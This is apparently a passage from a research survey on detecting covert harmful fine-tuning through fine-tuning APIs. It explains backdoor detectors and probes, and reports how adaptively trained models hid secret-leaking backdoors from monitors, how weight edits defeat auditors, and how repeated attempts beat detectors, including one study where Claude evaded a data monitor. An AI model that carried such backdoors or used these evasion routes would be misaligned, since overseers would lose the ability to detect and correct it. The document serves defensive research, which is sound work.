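The only benign fine-tune that Haselhorst and colleagues describe testing is the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, which served as a control for the two Chinese models. Prompts about sensitive Chinese politics scored below average on it, but the researchers don't report how high the other groups scored, so the method's false positive rate for whole models is unknown. If 518 scores follow a bell curve, the highest will usually be about three standard deviations above the mean by chance. The Harry Potter group clearly exceeds that. Another backdoor made the model favour redistribution when a user claimed to have a federal job and asked about policy. The groups that hinted at its trigger scored only 2.8 to 3.1, which a clean model could easily produce.

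The researchers scored the 512 texts they had sampled from the Harry Potter model, and the only relevant one ranked second, between the number 13427 and a piece of arithmetic.

A benign customer's private notation would probably cause a stronger false alarm than random numbers do. Ordinary user prompts don't contain the notation, so the copy can't learn it, and prompts that use it should score high for the same reason as coded requests for explosives. The model that cheated on coding tasks shows the same problem. Its highest-scoring group consisted of prompts that explain how answers will be graded, but it had trained almost entirely on graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can hardly tell whether such a result reflects a disposition to cheat or just training in that area.

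A more specific check might be whether harmful requests in plain English rank near the top. Halawi and colleagues included refusals of such requests in their training data to hide the attack from safety tests, and this could produce a difference from the original model that most customers' data would not. Nobody has tested this, and some honest customers' models would show a similar difference because benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

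### Following a prompt through the layers

Layerwise convergence fingerprints don't need the original model. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, compare each new prompt with 200 clean ones run on the same model. The detector works before the model writes anything, using the activations at the prompt's last token. It calculates how much they change from each layer to the next, and how unusual that change is:

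$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert$$

The mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ come from the clean prompts, separately for each number in the list. A shift of 0.5 therefore counts as half a standard deviation where clean prompts normally vary by 1, and as ten where they normally vary by 0.05. The detector then puts the scores of all layers on a common scale, as a vector $z$ with mean $\bar z$ over the clean prompts, and combines them:

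$$D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\bar z)}$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the layers' scores normally vary together, so the detector doesn't count two layers whose scores always move together as separate evidence. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the service returns a safe fallback message instead of an answer.

Min and colleagues tested 56 backdoored versions of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some triggers were words, and others were sentence structures or writing styles, which are a little closer to a code. With the detector running, the backdoors still worked on 0.7% to 9.4% of triggered prompts on average, depending on the model. Two models that misbehaved even on clean prompts account for much of the higher figures.

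The detector also blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts, although the researchers had aimed for 10%. On the unmodified models, which they used to test jailbreaks, it blocked 13% to 22%. These are shares of prompts, so they don't show how many benign fine-tunes a provider would flag. But most customers would not accept a detector that blocks one ordinary prompt in seven.

The score measures only how unusual a prompt is compared with the 200 clean ones, and Min and colleagues found that general instructions were a poor baseline for email or coding questions. A provider that used general prompts as its baseline would probably block a benign customer's private notation. If it used the customer's own training prompts instead, the baseline would include an attacker's code. That might help, because only about 2% of the text in Halawi and colleagues' attack was harmful. The detector would then compare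 harmful coded requests mainly with harmless coded text, which is the right comparison for detecting harm. However, Min and colleagues did not test hidden codes.

### Features that only seem new

Other methods try to list the concepts that fine-tuning added. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary of features (directions in the activations) for both models to find features that only one of them uses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding, in each of ten test models, a feature that affected the trained behaviour, with no false positives. But the paper counts a false positive when the method finds no such feature in a model, so this result doesn't measure how often a provider would wrongly flag a benign fine-tune.

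A feature that seems new may also represent a concept the original model already had. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that dictionary methods can't yet distinguish this from adding a concept. A provider that found a feature for explosives in a customer's model would still have to check whether the original had one too.

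### What a change in the weights shows

The other approach compares weights, and doesn't necessarily require running either model. A small example shows what a weight change can reveal. Take a layer that multiplies a two-number activation $a$ by a matrix $W$. At each training step, gradient descent changes $W$ by a column of numbers, which says how the output should move, times the activation written as a row. If the activation is the same at every step, for instance because every example contains the same trigger, all the changes add up to one column $g$ times one row:

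$$\Delta W = g\,a^\top$$

With $a = (3, 4)$ and $g = (0.8, 0.6)$, this is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.4 & 3.2\\1.8 & 2.4\end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

A provider sees only the matrix of four numbers, but can recover the form on the right using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into such products. The row $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the input direction that triggers the change, the column $(0.8, 0.6)$ is what the layer then adds to its output, and the singular value 5 is the strength. An activation of $(3, 4)$ produces an extra output of $(20, 15)$, while $(4, -3)$ produces none.

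The decomposition has recovered the activation the trigger caused without anyone knowing the trigger. But the numbers would be the same if the customer had only taught the model that a part number means "gearbox". To learn what the change is for, someone has to translate the directions into words or find prompts that activate them.

Real training uses many different examples, so the change is a sum of many such products, each with its own singular value. Repeating a single lesson across examples should make one singular value much larger than the rest.

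### Classifying adapters by their singular values

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, turn this into a classifier. It takes a LoRA adapter and examines the changes to four attention matrices in one layer. For each matrix it calculates five numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, how heavy-tailed its entries are, and two measures of concentration. With singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, the measures of concentration are

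$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \text{where } \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

In the example above, $E$ is 1 and $H$ is 0. For a rank-16 adapter with 16 equal singular values, $E$ would be 0.06 and $H$ would be 2.8. A logistic regression converts the resulting 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then labeled 50 new benign and 50 new backdoored adapters without error. This is the only method here with a measured false positive rate on benign fine-tunes. With no false alarms in 50 benign adapters, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, by the same exact calculation as for Egler and colleagues' auditor.

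The benign test adapters were also easy to classify. They came from four public datasets of instructions, maths problems and reading questions, and the classifier's training set included other adapters from all four. None had been trained on a rare language or a private notation. The backdoors used only two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and both had appeared in training. So this is a targeted detector, even though it doesn't have to be given the trigger in a particular adapter.

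The classifier probably detects the concentrated change that narrow, repeated training produces. A benign customer who trains a model to end every reply with the same slogan might produce a similar change. Teaching a model to read and write a code takes thousands of varied examples, which may spread the change over many directions. If so, the classifier would flag the harmless slogan training and miss an attack that uses a code.

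The main direction can occasionally be translated into words. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for one of the Llama model's attention matrices by finding the tokens that the direction promotes most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, words that the backdoor makes the model write, such as "HACK", ranked about fifth on average. When 1% was poisoned, they were usually missing from the top 20.

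### Watching the main directions in use

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the same decomposition to monitor prompts. The method takes the weight changes in two matrices of each layer and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each. As the model processes ordinary traffic, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any later prompt whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

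The false positive rate has a simple limit. After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, the next one is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n$, so it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

With 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts, that rate is 4%. In the tests on backdoored models, the measured rate on ordinary prompts was below 1%. The monitor caught at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups. In the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger included words such as "OpenAI" that also appear in ordinary traffic.

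Zhong and Raghunathan provide the clearest evidence on whether such a method detects harm. They examined a model that answers harmful requests when a trigger is present. A probe built from a pair of sentences, one asking for cheerful words and the other for curses, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. One of the directions in the weight change did cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from the rest, whether or not they were harmful, so it detected what the model had been taught to recognise rather than harm.

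They also applied the method to three public models that nobody had attacked, and collected the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. These revealed training on maths, refusals, emoji and prompts for an image generator. The emoji finding was confirmed when the Qwen model used them in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 6% for Llama. The method worked well as an audit, but a provider that treated every strong direction as a warning would have flagged all three models.

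### What the false positive rates count

The published error rates measure different things, and a provider can't compare them directly.

| Method | Models tested | False positives reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average activation difference (Minder and colleagues) | 33 narrow fine-tunes | None |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | 12 models with conditional behaviours | None for whole models |
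| Layerwise fingerprints (Min and colleagues) | 56 backdoored models | 12–16% of clean prompts |
| Singular values of adapters (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 150 benign and 150 backdoored adapters | 0 of 50 benign adapters for each of three models |
| Main weight directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Backdoored models and models trained to forget a topic | Under 2% of ordinary prompts |

Newer work has the same gap. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) compares activation and weight methods on several backdoors, including some that make a model comply with harmful requests. It uses a score to rank the methods and states that this score is "not a detector".

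A fair test would need three groups of models fine-tuned from the same original. The first would learn a code and how to give harmful answers in it, the second only the code, and the third ordinary customer tasks. A method that only separates the first two groups from the third detects new codes, so it would also have to separate the first group from the second to show that it detects harm. Researchers could produce the second group by stopping the attacks in Youstra and colleagues' benchmark after the first stage of training, which teaches only the code.

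Those models would not be entirely safe, though, since harmless training in a code was enough to make GPT-4 answer some harmful requests written in it. A warning that a customer has taught the model a new code would be useful even if the customer is honest, because the provider could then test whether the model still refuses harmful requests in that code.

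## Does detection survive an attacker who plans for it?

Detection usually does not fully survive an attacker who plans for it and controls the training. Researchers who trained models to evade a particular detector have mostly succeeded, at least in part. A customer of a fine-tuning API has much less control because the provider runs the training, and there is little direct evidence on how well such a customer could evade detection.

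### What the attacker knows and controls

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the attack to pass it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as adaptive if the attacker used the output of a detector of the same kind to create or select it. Some attackers have an exact copy of the provider's detector, and others can only build a similar one. An attacker might also be able to query the real detector and learn from its verdicts, such as a fine-tuning service's rejection of a job.

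The attacker's control over training matters at least as much. An API customer supplies only examples and perhaps a few settings, so they can't configure the provider's training to keep the activations normal. Someone who trains an open model privately can reward anything they can measure, including a low score on a detector.

An attacker who publishes a model can edit its weights after fine-tuning to avoid detection. In *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, Merrill and Medley (2026) used such an edit on seven models and cut the introspection adapter's detection rate from 100% to between 0% and 20%. The edit took little compute and didn't noticeably change the models' outputs. An attacker who fine-tunes through an API can't do this because they never have the weights.

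### Models trained to look like the original

The most thorough study of an adaptive attacker concerns models that leak secrets. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal and colleagues started with the five leaking models, of 8 to 14 billion parameters, that at least one of their two probes (one linear, one neural-network) had caught. They then trained these models further to resemble the originals internally while still leaking the secret. Neither probe caught any of the adapted models.

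The table shows how often the secret came through intact before and after this adaptation. It also shows how many percentage points lower the adapted models scored than the originals, both on average across six ability tests and on the maths test alone.

| Model | Secrets intact, before | Secrets intact, adapted | Average ability | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0% | 70.1% | −2.7 | −5.9 |
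| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 72.7% | −5.4 | −8.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5% | 79.2% | −8.3 | −19.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.5% | 68.3% | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5% | 58.2% | −1.3 | −0.6 |

The adapted models leaked more reliably than before, so the attacker didn't have to give up the leak to evade the probes. The increase doesn't show that hiding improves the channel, because the researchers had deliberately stopped the first round of training early. The loss of ability wouldn't expose most of these models either. Even Ministral's 19-point drop in maths is smaller than the 25-point drop in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after harmless training on invented news.

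The researchers did not use the neural-network probe in the adaptation, so its failure suggests that the hiding also works against detectors it was not designed to evade. Making the network wider rarely helped, though a very wide one worked on Phi-4.

The detection rule made evasion easier than necessary because it flagged a model only if a probe's score exceeded the threshold at every layer tested. A model could pass by looking normal at just one layer. A provider could instead flag a model when any layer looks unusual, but with four layers and a 5% false positive rate at each, the overall rate could be as high as 20%. Under either rule, setting thresholds on the original models doesn't establish the false positive rate for customers' models.

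### Why hiding from a probe takes freedom of wording

The adapted models' answers still contain the secret, and the activations determine the answers, so the activations must contain it too. Westphal and colleagues ask what form the secret must take in the activations if nothing about them looks unusual.

They divide the activations into two parts. One part, $V$, depends only on how the prompt happens to be worded. "Can you fix my bike?" and "My bike needs fixing, any ideas?" ask for the same thing but differ in $V$. The other part, $U$, is everything else. Let $S$ be the secret and $C$ the topic. A well-hidden model then meets two conditions:

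- Someone who knows the code can recover the secret from the output, with at most $\delta$ bits of uncertainty left.
- For any given topic, $U$ has the same distribution as in the original model, whatever the secret is.

The uncertainty about the secret, $H(S \mid C)$, splits into three terms:

$$H(S\mid C) = I(S;U\mid C) + I(S;V\mid U,C) + H(S\mid U,V,C)$$

The first term on the right is what $U$ reveals about the secret, the second is what $V$ adds once $U$ is known, and the third is what remains unknown given both. The second condition makes the first term zero, because $U$ can't reveal anything about the secret if it looks the same for every secret. The third term is at most $\delta$, because $U$ and $V$ together determine the output. This leaves

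$$I(S;V\mid U,C) \;\ge\; H(S\mid C) - \delta$$

So nearly all the information about the secret is available only from $U$ and $V$ together. The wording part alone reveals nothing, because the prompt's wording is unrelated to the secret.

Exclusive-or is the simplest example of such a combination. It gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose the wording bit is 0 for a question and 1 for a command, and the model's activations carry the exclusive-or of this bit and a secret bit:

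| Wording bit | Secret bit | Signal in the activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (question) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (question) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (command) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (command) | 1 | 0 |

If questions and commands are equally common, the signal is 1 half the time for either value of the secret bit. A detector given only the signal or only the wording therefore gets no information about the secret bit, but the two together determine it exactly. A linear probe fails even with both, because no weighted sum of two bits reproduces exclusive-or. A small neural network could learn this example, but it would need far more data if the secret depended on many features of the wording at once.

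We can estimate how much freedom of wording the adapted models would need. A secret of four random printable characters has $95^4$ possible values, or about 26.3 bits of uncertainty. The adapted Qwen3 8B transmitted 98.7% of bits correctly, so the receiver has at most 3.2 bits of uncertainty left. If the model met the second condition exactly, at least 23 bits of the secret would have to depend on the prompt's wording.

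### Fixing the wording

The wording can't supply more information than it contains. If the test prompts allow only $H(V \mid U,C)$ bits of variation in the wording part, the rest of the secret must show up in $U$:

$$I(S;U\mid C) \;\ge\; H(S\mid C) - \delta - H(V\mid U,C)$$

With 5 bits of variation, for example, $U$ would have to reveal at least 18 bits of Qwen's secret. A defender who asks only questions keeps the first two rows of the exclusive-or table, where the signal equals the secret bit.

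Westphal and colleagues therefore wrote prompts from a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", varying only the task and the object. They ran the probes on batches of 2,000 prompts, gradually replacing diverse prompts with template ones. The probes' scores on the adapted models rose as the share of template prompts grew, until both probes separated all five models from their originals. The models still leaked 52% to 77% of secrets intact.

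The topic has to keep changing. When the researchers used the same prompt throughout and changed the secret, even the original models' activations revealed a lot about the secret, because nothing else varied.

These results fit the theory but don't prove it. The adapted models passed two probes, a much weaker requirement than matching the original's distribution exactly. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that the models had learned to hide on varied prompts, and detection may have returned because the hiding didn't carry over to an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Researchers could test this with prompts that are just as unfamiliar but vary in wording.

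The study did not test an attacker who expects the template. If the theory is right, such an attacker has few ways to avoid detection, but if the simpler explanation is right, preparing for prompts like it may be enough. The theorem also leaves a gap, because a probe that pools all topics can miss information that depends on the topic. Westphal and colleagues did not run benign fine-tunes on the template prompts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

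### Informed attacks on the comparison detectors

Min and colleagues tested their layerwise fingerprints, which flag prompts that take an unusual path through the layers, against an attacker who knew the whole method and had the detector's calibration statistics. The attacker trained the model to score low on the detector. The table shows how often each of three backdoors still worked with the detector running, as the researchers put more weight on evasion.

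| Weight on evasion | Trigger word | Trigger phrase for context | Trigger instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 15.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| High | 16.5% | 4.0% | 76.5% |

Min and colleagues argue that the detector holds up because the attacker has to suppress the signal at every layer at once. A version that monitored a single layer did much worse, missing 35% to 98.5% of triggered prompts. They also suggest that each backdoor can be hidden only up to a point, because more pressure to hide it would stop it from working. But an attacker can try all three triggers and keep the best, so the 76.5% is the relevant figure. The test covered only one of their four models and one of their two harmful behaviours.

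Activation-matched fine-tuning trains a copy of the original model to imitate the suspect, then looks for prompts where the copy and the suspect still differ. It did better in one sense, because training the backdoor to evade it also weakened the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter backdoor six times with a penalty for internal differences from the original. The penalty reduced the share of triggers that the backdoor responded to from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

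The detector's signal weakened too. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which had ranked first among the 518 groups, dropped to between 9th and 86th. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have found them for just one of the six adapted models. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but an attacker may find that acceptable. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers call their analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor.

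The classifier that examines the singular values of a LoRA adapter has not been tested against an attacker who plans for it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who ignores the detector, so the classifier's perfect score does not show how well it would detect an adaptive one. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could try to spread the harmful change more evenly over the weights, and they leave robustness to such attackers as an open problem.

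### How much a customer could do with data alone

In all these tests, the attacker directly controlled what the training rewarded. An API customer can influence the activations only indirectly, through the choice of examples, and can't see them. The success rates above are therefore probably too pessimistic for a provider, though nobody has measured by how much.

An attacker can beat some detectors just by choosing the training examples. Adding refusals to the training data let Halawi and colleagues' model pass plain-English safety tests. Minder and colleagues found that adding web text largely hid the training topic in the activation differences they measured. Any customer can add ordinary text to a training file. But adding ordinary data did not stop Westphal and colleagues' probes from reconstructing leaked secrets.

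The results probably differ because the detectors measure different things. The average difference in activations depends on narrow training, which an attacker can easily broaden. The probes measure how strongly the activations depend on the secret, and the leak can't work without that dependence. For coded harmful answers, the equivalent of the probes would be a detector that responds to the harmful meaning. A customer can't remove that meaning without losing the answers, though clever training data might change how the model represents it.

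The most informative experiment would give an attacker a full description of the detector and control over only the training file. Balcells Obeso and colleagues ran this experiment on a monitor that reads the training data, and Claude eventually evaded it. Egler and colleagues came closest to running it on a detector that also examines the model. They tried to distract their auditor with text planted in the training file, but the attempt failed.

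Egler and colleagues warn that attackers may invent new attacks to evade their auditor. They also warn that a detection rate of about 50% already lets many attacks through, so an attacker might not need to adapt at all. At their measured rate of 56.2%, an attacker who submitted three jobs from separate accounts would get at least one past the auditor 82% of the time, if the three audits were independent.

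### Keeping part of the detector secret

An attacker with an exact copy of a detector can test attacks privately until one passes, and the provider sees only the final version. Cryptographers avoid this problem by assuming the enemy knows the whole method except a secret key. Aremu and colleagues apply the same idea to monitoring a model in use.

In their method, activation watermarking, the provider uses a secret key to pick a random direction $w_\ell$ in the activations of each of several layers. It then fine-tunes its own model so that the activations point towards these directions during harmful answers and away from them during harmless ones. A penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to what they were. When the model is in use, the detector measures at each token $t$ how well the activations line up with the secret directions,

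$$c_t = \sum_\ell \cos\!\big(h_t^\ell,\, w_\ell\big),$$

and averages this over the answer, giving later tokens more weight.

An ordinary probe finds a direction that the model already uses for harm, so an attacker who trains their own probe will find much the same one. If the keys are random directions instead, practising against one should reveal little about another, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

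Aremu and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN, a program that searches for prompts that get a model to give harmful answers. In the adaptive version, the program also searched for prompts that got past a stand-in for the detector. For activation watermarking, the stand-in used a different key from the real detector. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

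| Monitor | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The researchers emphasise the 37% evasion rate, which is less than half the rate for any other monitor. But an attacker can use the ordinary attack instead, which gets past the watermark 68% of the time. When each monitor faces the attack that works better against it, the secret key reduces evasion from about 90% to 68%. This is a real improvement, but the detector still misses most of the harmful answers. Practising helped the attacker against the probe but not against the watermark. This is the clearest evidence for the key itself, because both monitors used the same data and layers.

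Attacking several keys at once didn't help much either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 got past four different keys, and six of those also got past a fifth. The watermark lowered the model's scores by up to 2.2 percentage points across seven standard tests.

These experiments concern jailbreak prompts, not harmful fine-tuning. In a fine-tuning service, the watermark would have to survive the customer's own training and respond to harmful answers written in a code that the provider has never seen. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector, and a provider that immediately rejected each suspicious job would let customers do so one job at a time.

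A provider that inspects the finished model can use secrecy more simply, because it can choose its tests after the customer has submitted the data. It could use a new prompt template for every job, or vary which layers it probes. To be sure of evading detection, the attacker would then need a model that looks normal under every test the provider might choose.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

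Such models exist, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants a hidden way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, one that the bank cannot discover.

They define a backdoor as undetectable if every efficient test gives practically the same results on backdoored and clean models. For any test $A$ that outputs 1 when it raises an alarm,

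$$\Big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{clean}) = 1]\Big| \;\le\; \text{a negligible amount}$$

No efficient test has a detection rate meaningfully higher than its false positive rate, so none does meaningfully better than flagging models at random. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Unlike Cachin's limit on detection, this one can hold even when the two distributions are very different, because telling them apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

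Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions, for testers with different access:

- **The tester can only query the model.** The backdoor can go into any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The model behaves abnormally only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the private key. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find a single input on which they differ.
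- **The tester can see the weights and the training data.** The proof covers only certain simple models, in which part of the network consists of random numbers. The attacker trains the model correctly on the correct data but chooses the random numbers dishonestly. For one type of model, finding the backdoor would mean solving lattice problems of the kind that some modern encryption relies on. For another, it rests on the presumed difficulty of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network.

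Both proofs assume an attacker who trains the model or changes it directly, which a customer of a fine-tuning API does not do. A provider chooses its own random numbers and can inspect the weights, so it may be able to detect the first kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues remark, without proof, that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, because earlier work had found statistical traces of such poisoning.

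### Could uploaded data create one?

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) comes closer to answering the question. It considers an attacker with a secret rule $R$ that determines which prompts trigger the backdoor. The attacker can convey $R$ to the model only through the training responses, by pairing a prompt with the harmful response if it satisfies $R$ and with a normal response otherwise.

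The central argument is short. If training on a set of examples $D$ successfully installs the backdoor, the trained model can tell which new prompts satisfy the rule:

$$\hat R(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model trained on } D \text{ gives the harmful response to } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model has therefore learned the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples, because then no efficient training could install it this way.

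Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on equivalent examples reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, in a way related to a hard problem in cryptography. On this rule, both the attacked models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

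For a provider, this result is weaker than it may sound, because the fine-tuned model is already a copy of the rule. Anyone can enter a prompt and see whether the backdoor responds. The hard part is finding a prompt that triggers it, and Kaneko's argument assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. The paper states that its results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

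A provider holds the training file, which normally contains some of the triggers. It can run every training prompt through the model, but if the harmful answers are encoded, it still has to recognise them as harmful. This was easy in Kaneko's experiments because the model always responded to a trigger with the same obvious sentence.

The proof also leaves the customer one possible route, because it assumes that the training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts on which the backdoor will be tested, and that the secret rule affects only the responses. A real customer also writes the prompts and could design them around a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way. The cryptographic backdoors in the paper's survey all relied on other methods, such as editing the weights or choosing the random numbers used in training, and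 a fine-tuning API allows neither.

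## How accurate must a detector be for a fine-tuning service?

A detector that rejects jobs automatically would need a false positive rate far below 1%. Most customers are presumably honest, so even rare false positives can outnumber the attacks. At the rates measured so far, a flag is a good reason to examine a job more closely, but not enough to reject it.

### What the rates mean for 100,000 jobs

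Suppose a service receives 100,000 jobs, 100 of them malicious, and runs the auditor that Egler and colleagues built on each one. In a small test, the auditor had a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, it would catch about 56 malicious jobs and miss 44. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 benign jobs, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

We can get the same result from Bayes' rule. Before the audit, the odds that a job is malicious are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate:

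$$\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{0.562}{0.01}\approx\frac{1}{18}$$

A pass changes the odds much less. The chance that a job is malicious falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,300.

The figure of 100 malicious jobs is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Malicious jobs per 100,000 | Caught | Benign jobs flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
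| 100 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 990 | 36% |

With 100 malicious jobs, half the flags would be correct if the false positive rate were 0.056%. To show that a detector achieves this rate, a provider would have to test it on about 6,500 separate benign models without a false alarm (using the exact 95% interval, as before), whereas Egler and colleagues had five.

The accuracy a detector needs also depends on what the provider does with flagged jobs. If the provider rejects them all, it turns away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stops. That makes sense only if a malicious model does at least 18 times as much damage as a wrongful rejection. This is easy to believe of a model that helps with biological weapons, but much harder of one that answers questions about pirating films.

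### Adding a second test

Now suppose the provider runs a second test with the same rates on every job, and the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Malicious jobs caught | Benign jobs flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 56 | 999 | 1 in 19 |
| Flag if both tests do | 32 | 10 | 3 in 4 |
| Flag if either test does | 81 | 1,988 | 1 in 26 |

Requiring both tests to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but then 68 of the 100 attacks get through.

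Two runs of the same auditor won't be independent, because both read the same file and reason about it in much the same way. For example, Egler and colleagues' auditor gave the benign protein model high risk scores because it thought the data would teach false medical information. A second copy would probably think so too. If $f$ is the false positive rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two verdicts on a benign job, the chance that both are wrong is

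$$f^2+\rho f(1-f)$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ on benign jobs, the two tests together flag 208 of them instead of 10. The same correlation on malicious jobs raises the number caught only from 32 to 37.

Using a different model as the second auditor might help. Egler and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 access to the data and the models, and it caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. They don't report how often the two were wrong about the same jobs, which a provider would need to know.

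A test that uses different evidence could be more useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose a check on the weights flagged 90% of malicious models and 10% of benign ones, independently of the auditor. Applied to the auditor's 1,055 flags, it would leave about 51 malicious jobs and 100 benign ones, so about one in three of the remaining flags would be correct. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how well a weight check detects coded attacks.

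### Attackers who try again

If an attacker makes $k$ attempts and the provider judges each one separately with detection rate $d$, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-d^k$$

If a detector catches 56.2% of malicious jobs and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 44% chance of evading it at least once in one attempt, 82% in three and 94% in five. To keep that chance to 10% over three attempts, the detector would have to catch 96.5% of malicious jobs. For ten attempts, it would have to catch 99%.

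The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of evading the detector. In practice, a detector catches some kinds of attack much more often than others, so an attacker may fail every time with one kind and succeed on the first try with another. An attacker who knows which kind the detector misses most often would start with that one.

Account records help because the provider can consider a customer's earlier jobs when judging a new one. But the obvious rules for closing accounts work badly. If the provider closes an account at the first flag, an attacker with one account still gets a harmful job through 44% of the time, and an honest customer who runs 50 jobs has a 39% chance of losing the account. If the provider waits for a third flag, only about one in 1,000 honest customers with 20 jobs loses the account, but an attacker who stops as soon as a job passes succeeds 82% of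 the time.

A flag would be more useful if it changed how the provider treats everything else from that account. The provider could apply a lower flagging threshold to later jobs and re-examine models that had already passed. It can still act on those models because it keeps the weights and can switch them off.

All this fails if the attacker can open a new account for every attempt. Identity checks make each new account harder to get, and a provider can look for accounts that upload similar files or share payment details. An attacker can get around both with stolen accounts or a new code, but each attempt then takes more work.

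### What providers check now

The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe in their documentation are fixed safety tests, which covert harmful fine-tuning is designed to pass.

After training, OpenAI assesses the model's behaviour in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and violence. If too many examples fail for any category's threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. All eight of Egler and colleagues' attacks got past the defences OpenAI had in 2025.

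Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 on its Azure cloud service. The company screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. It keeps only the final verdict on whether the model can be deployed.

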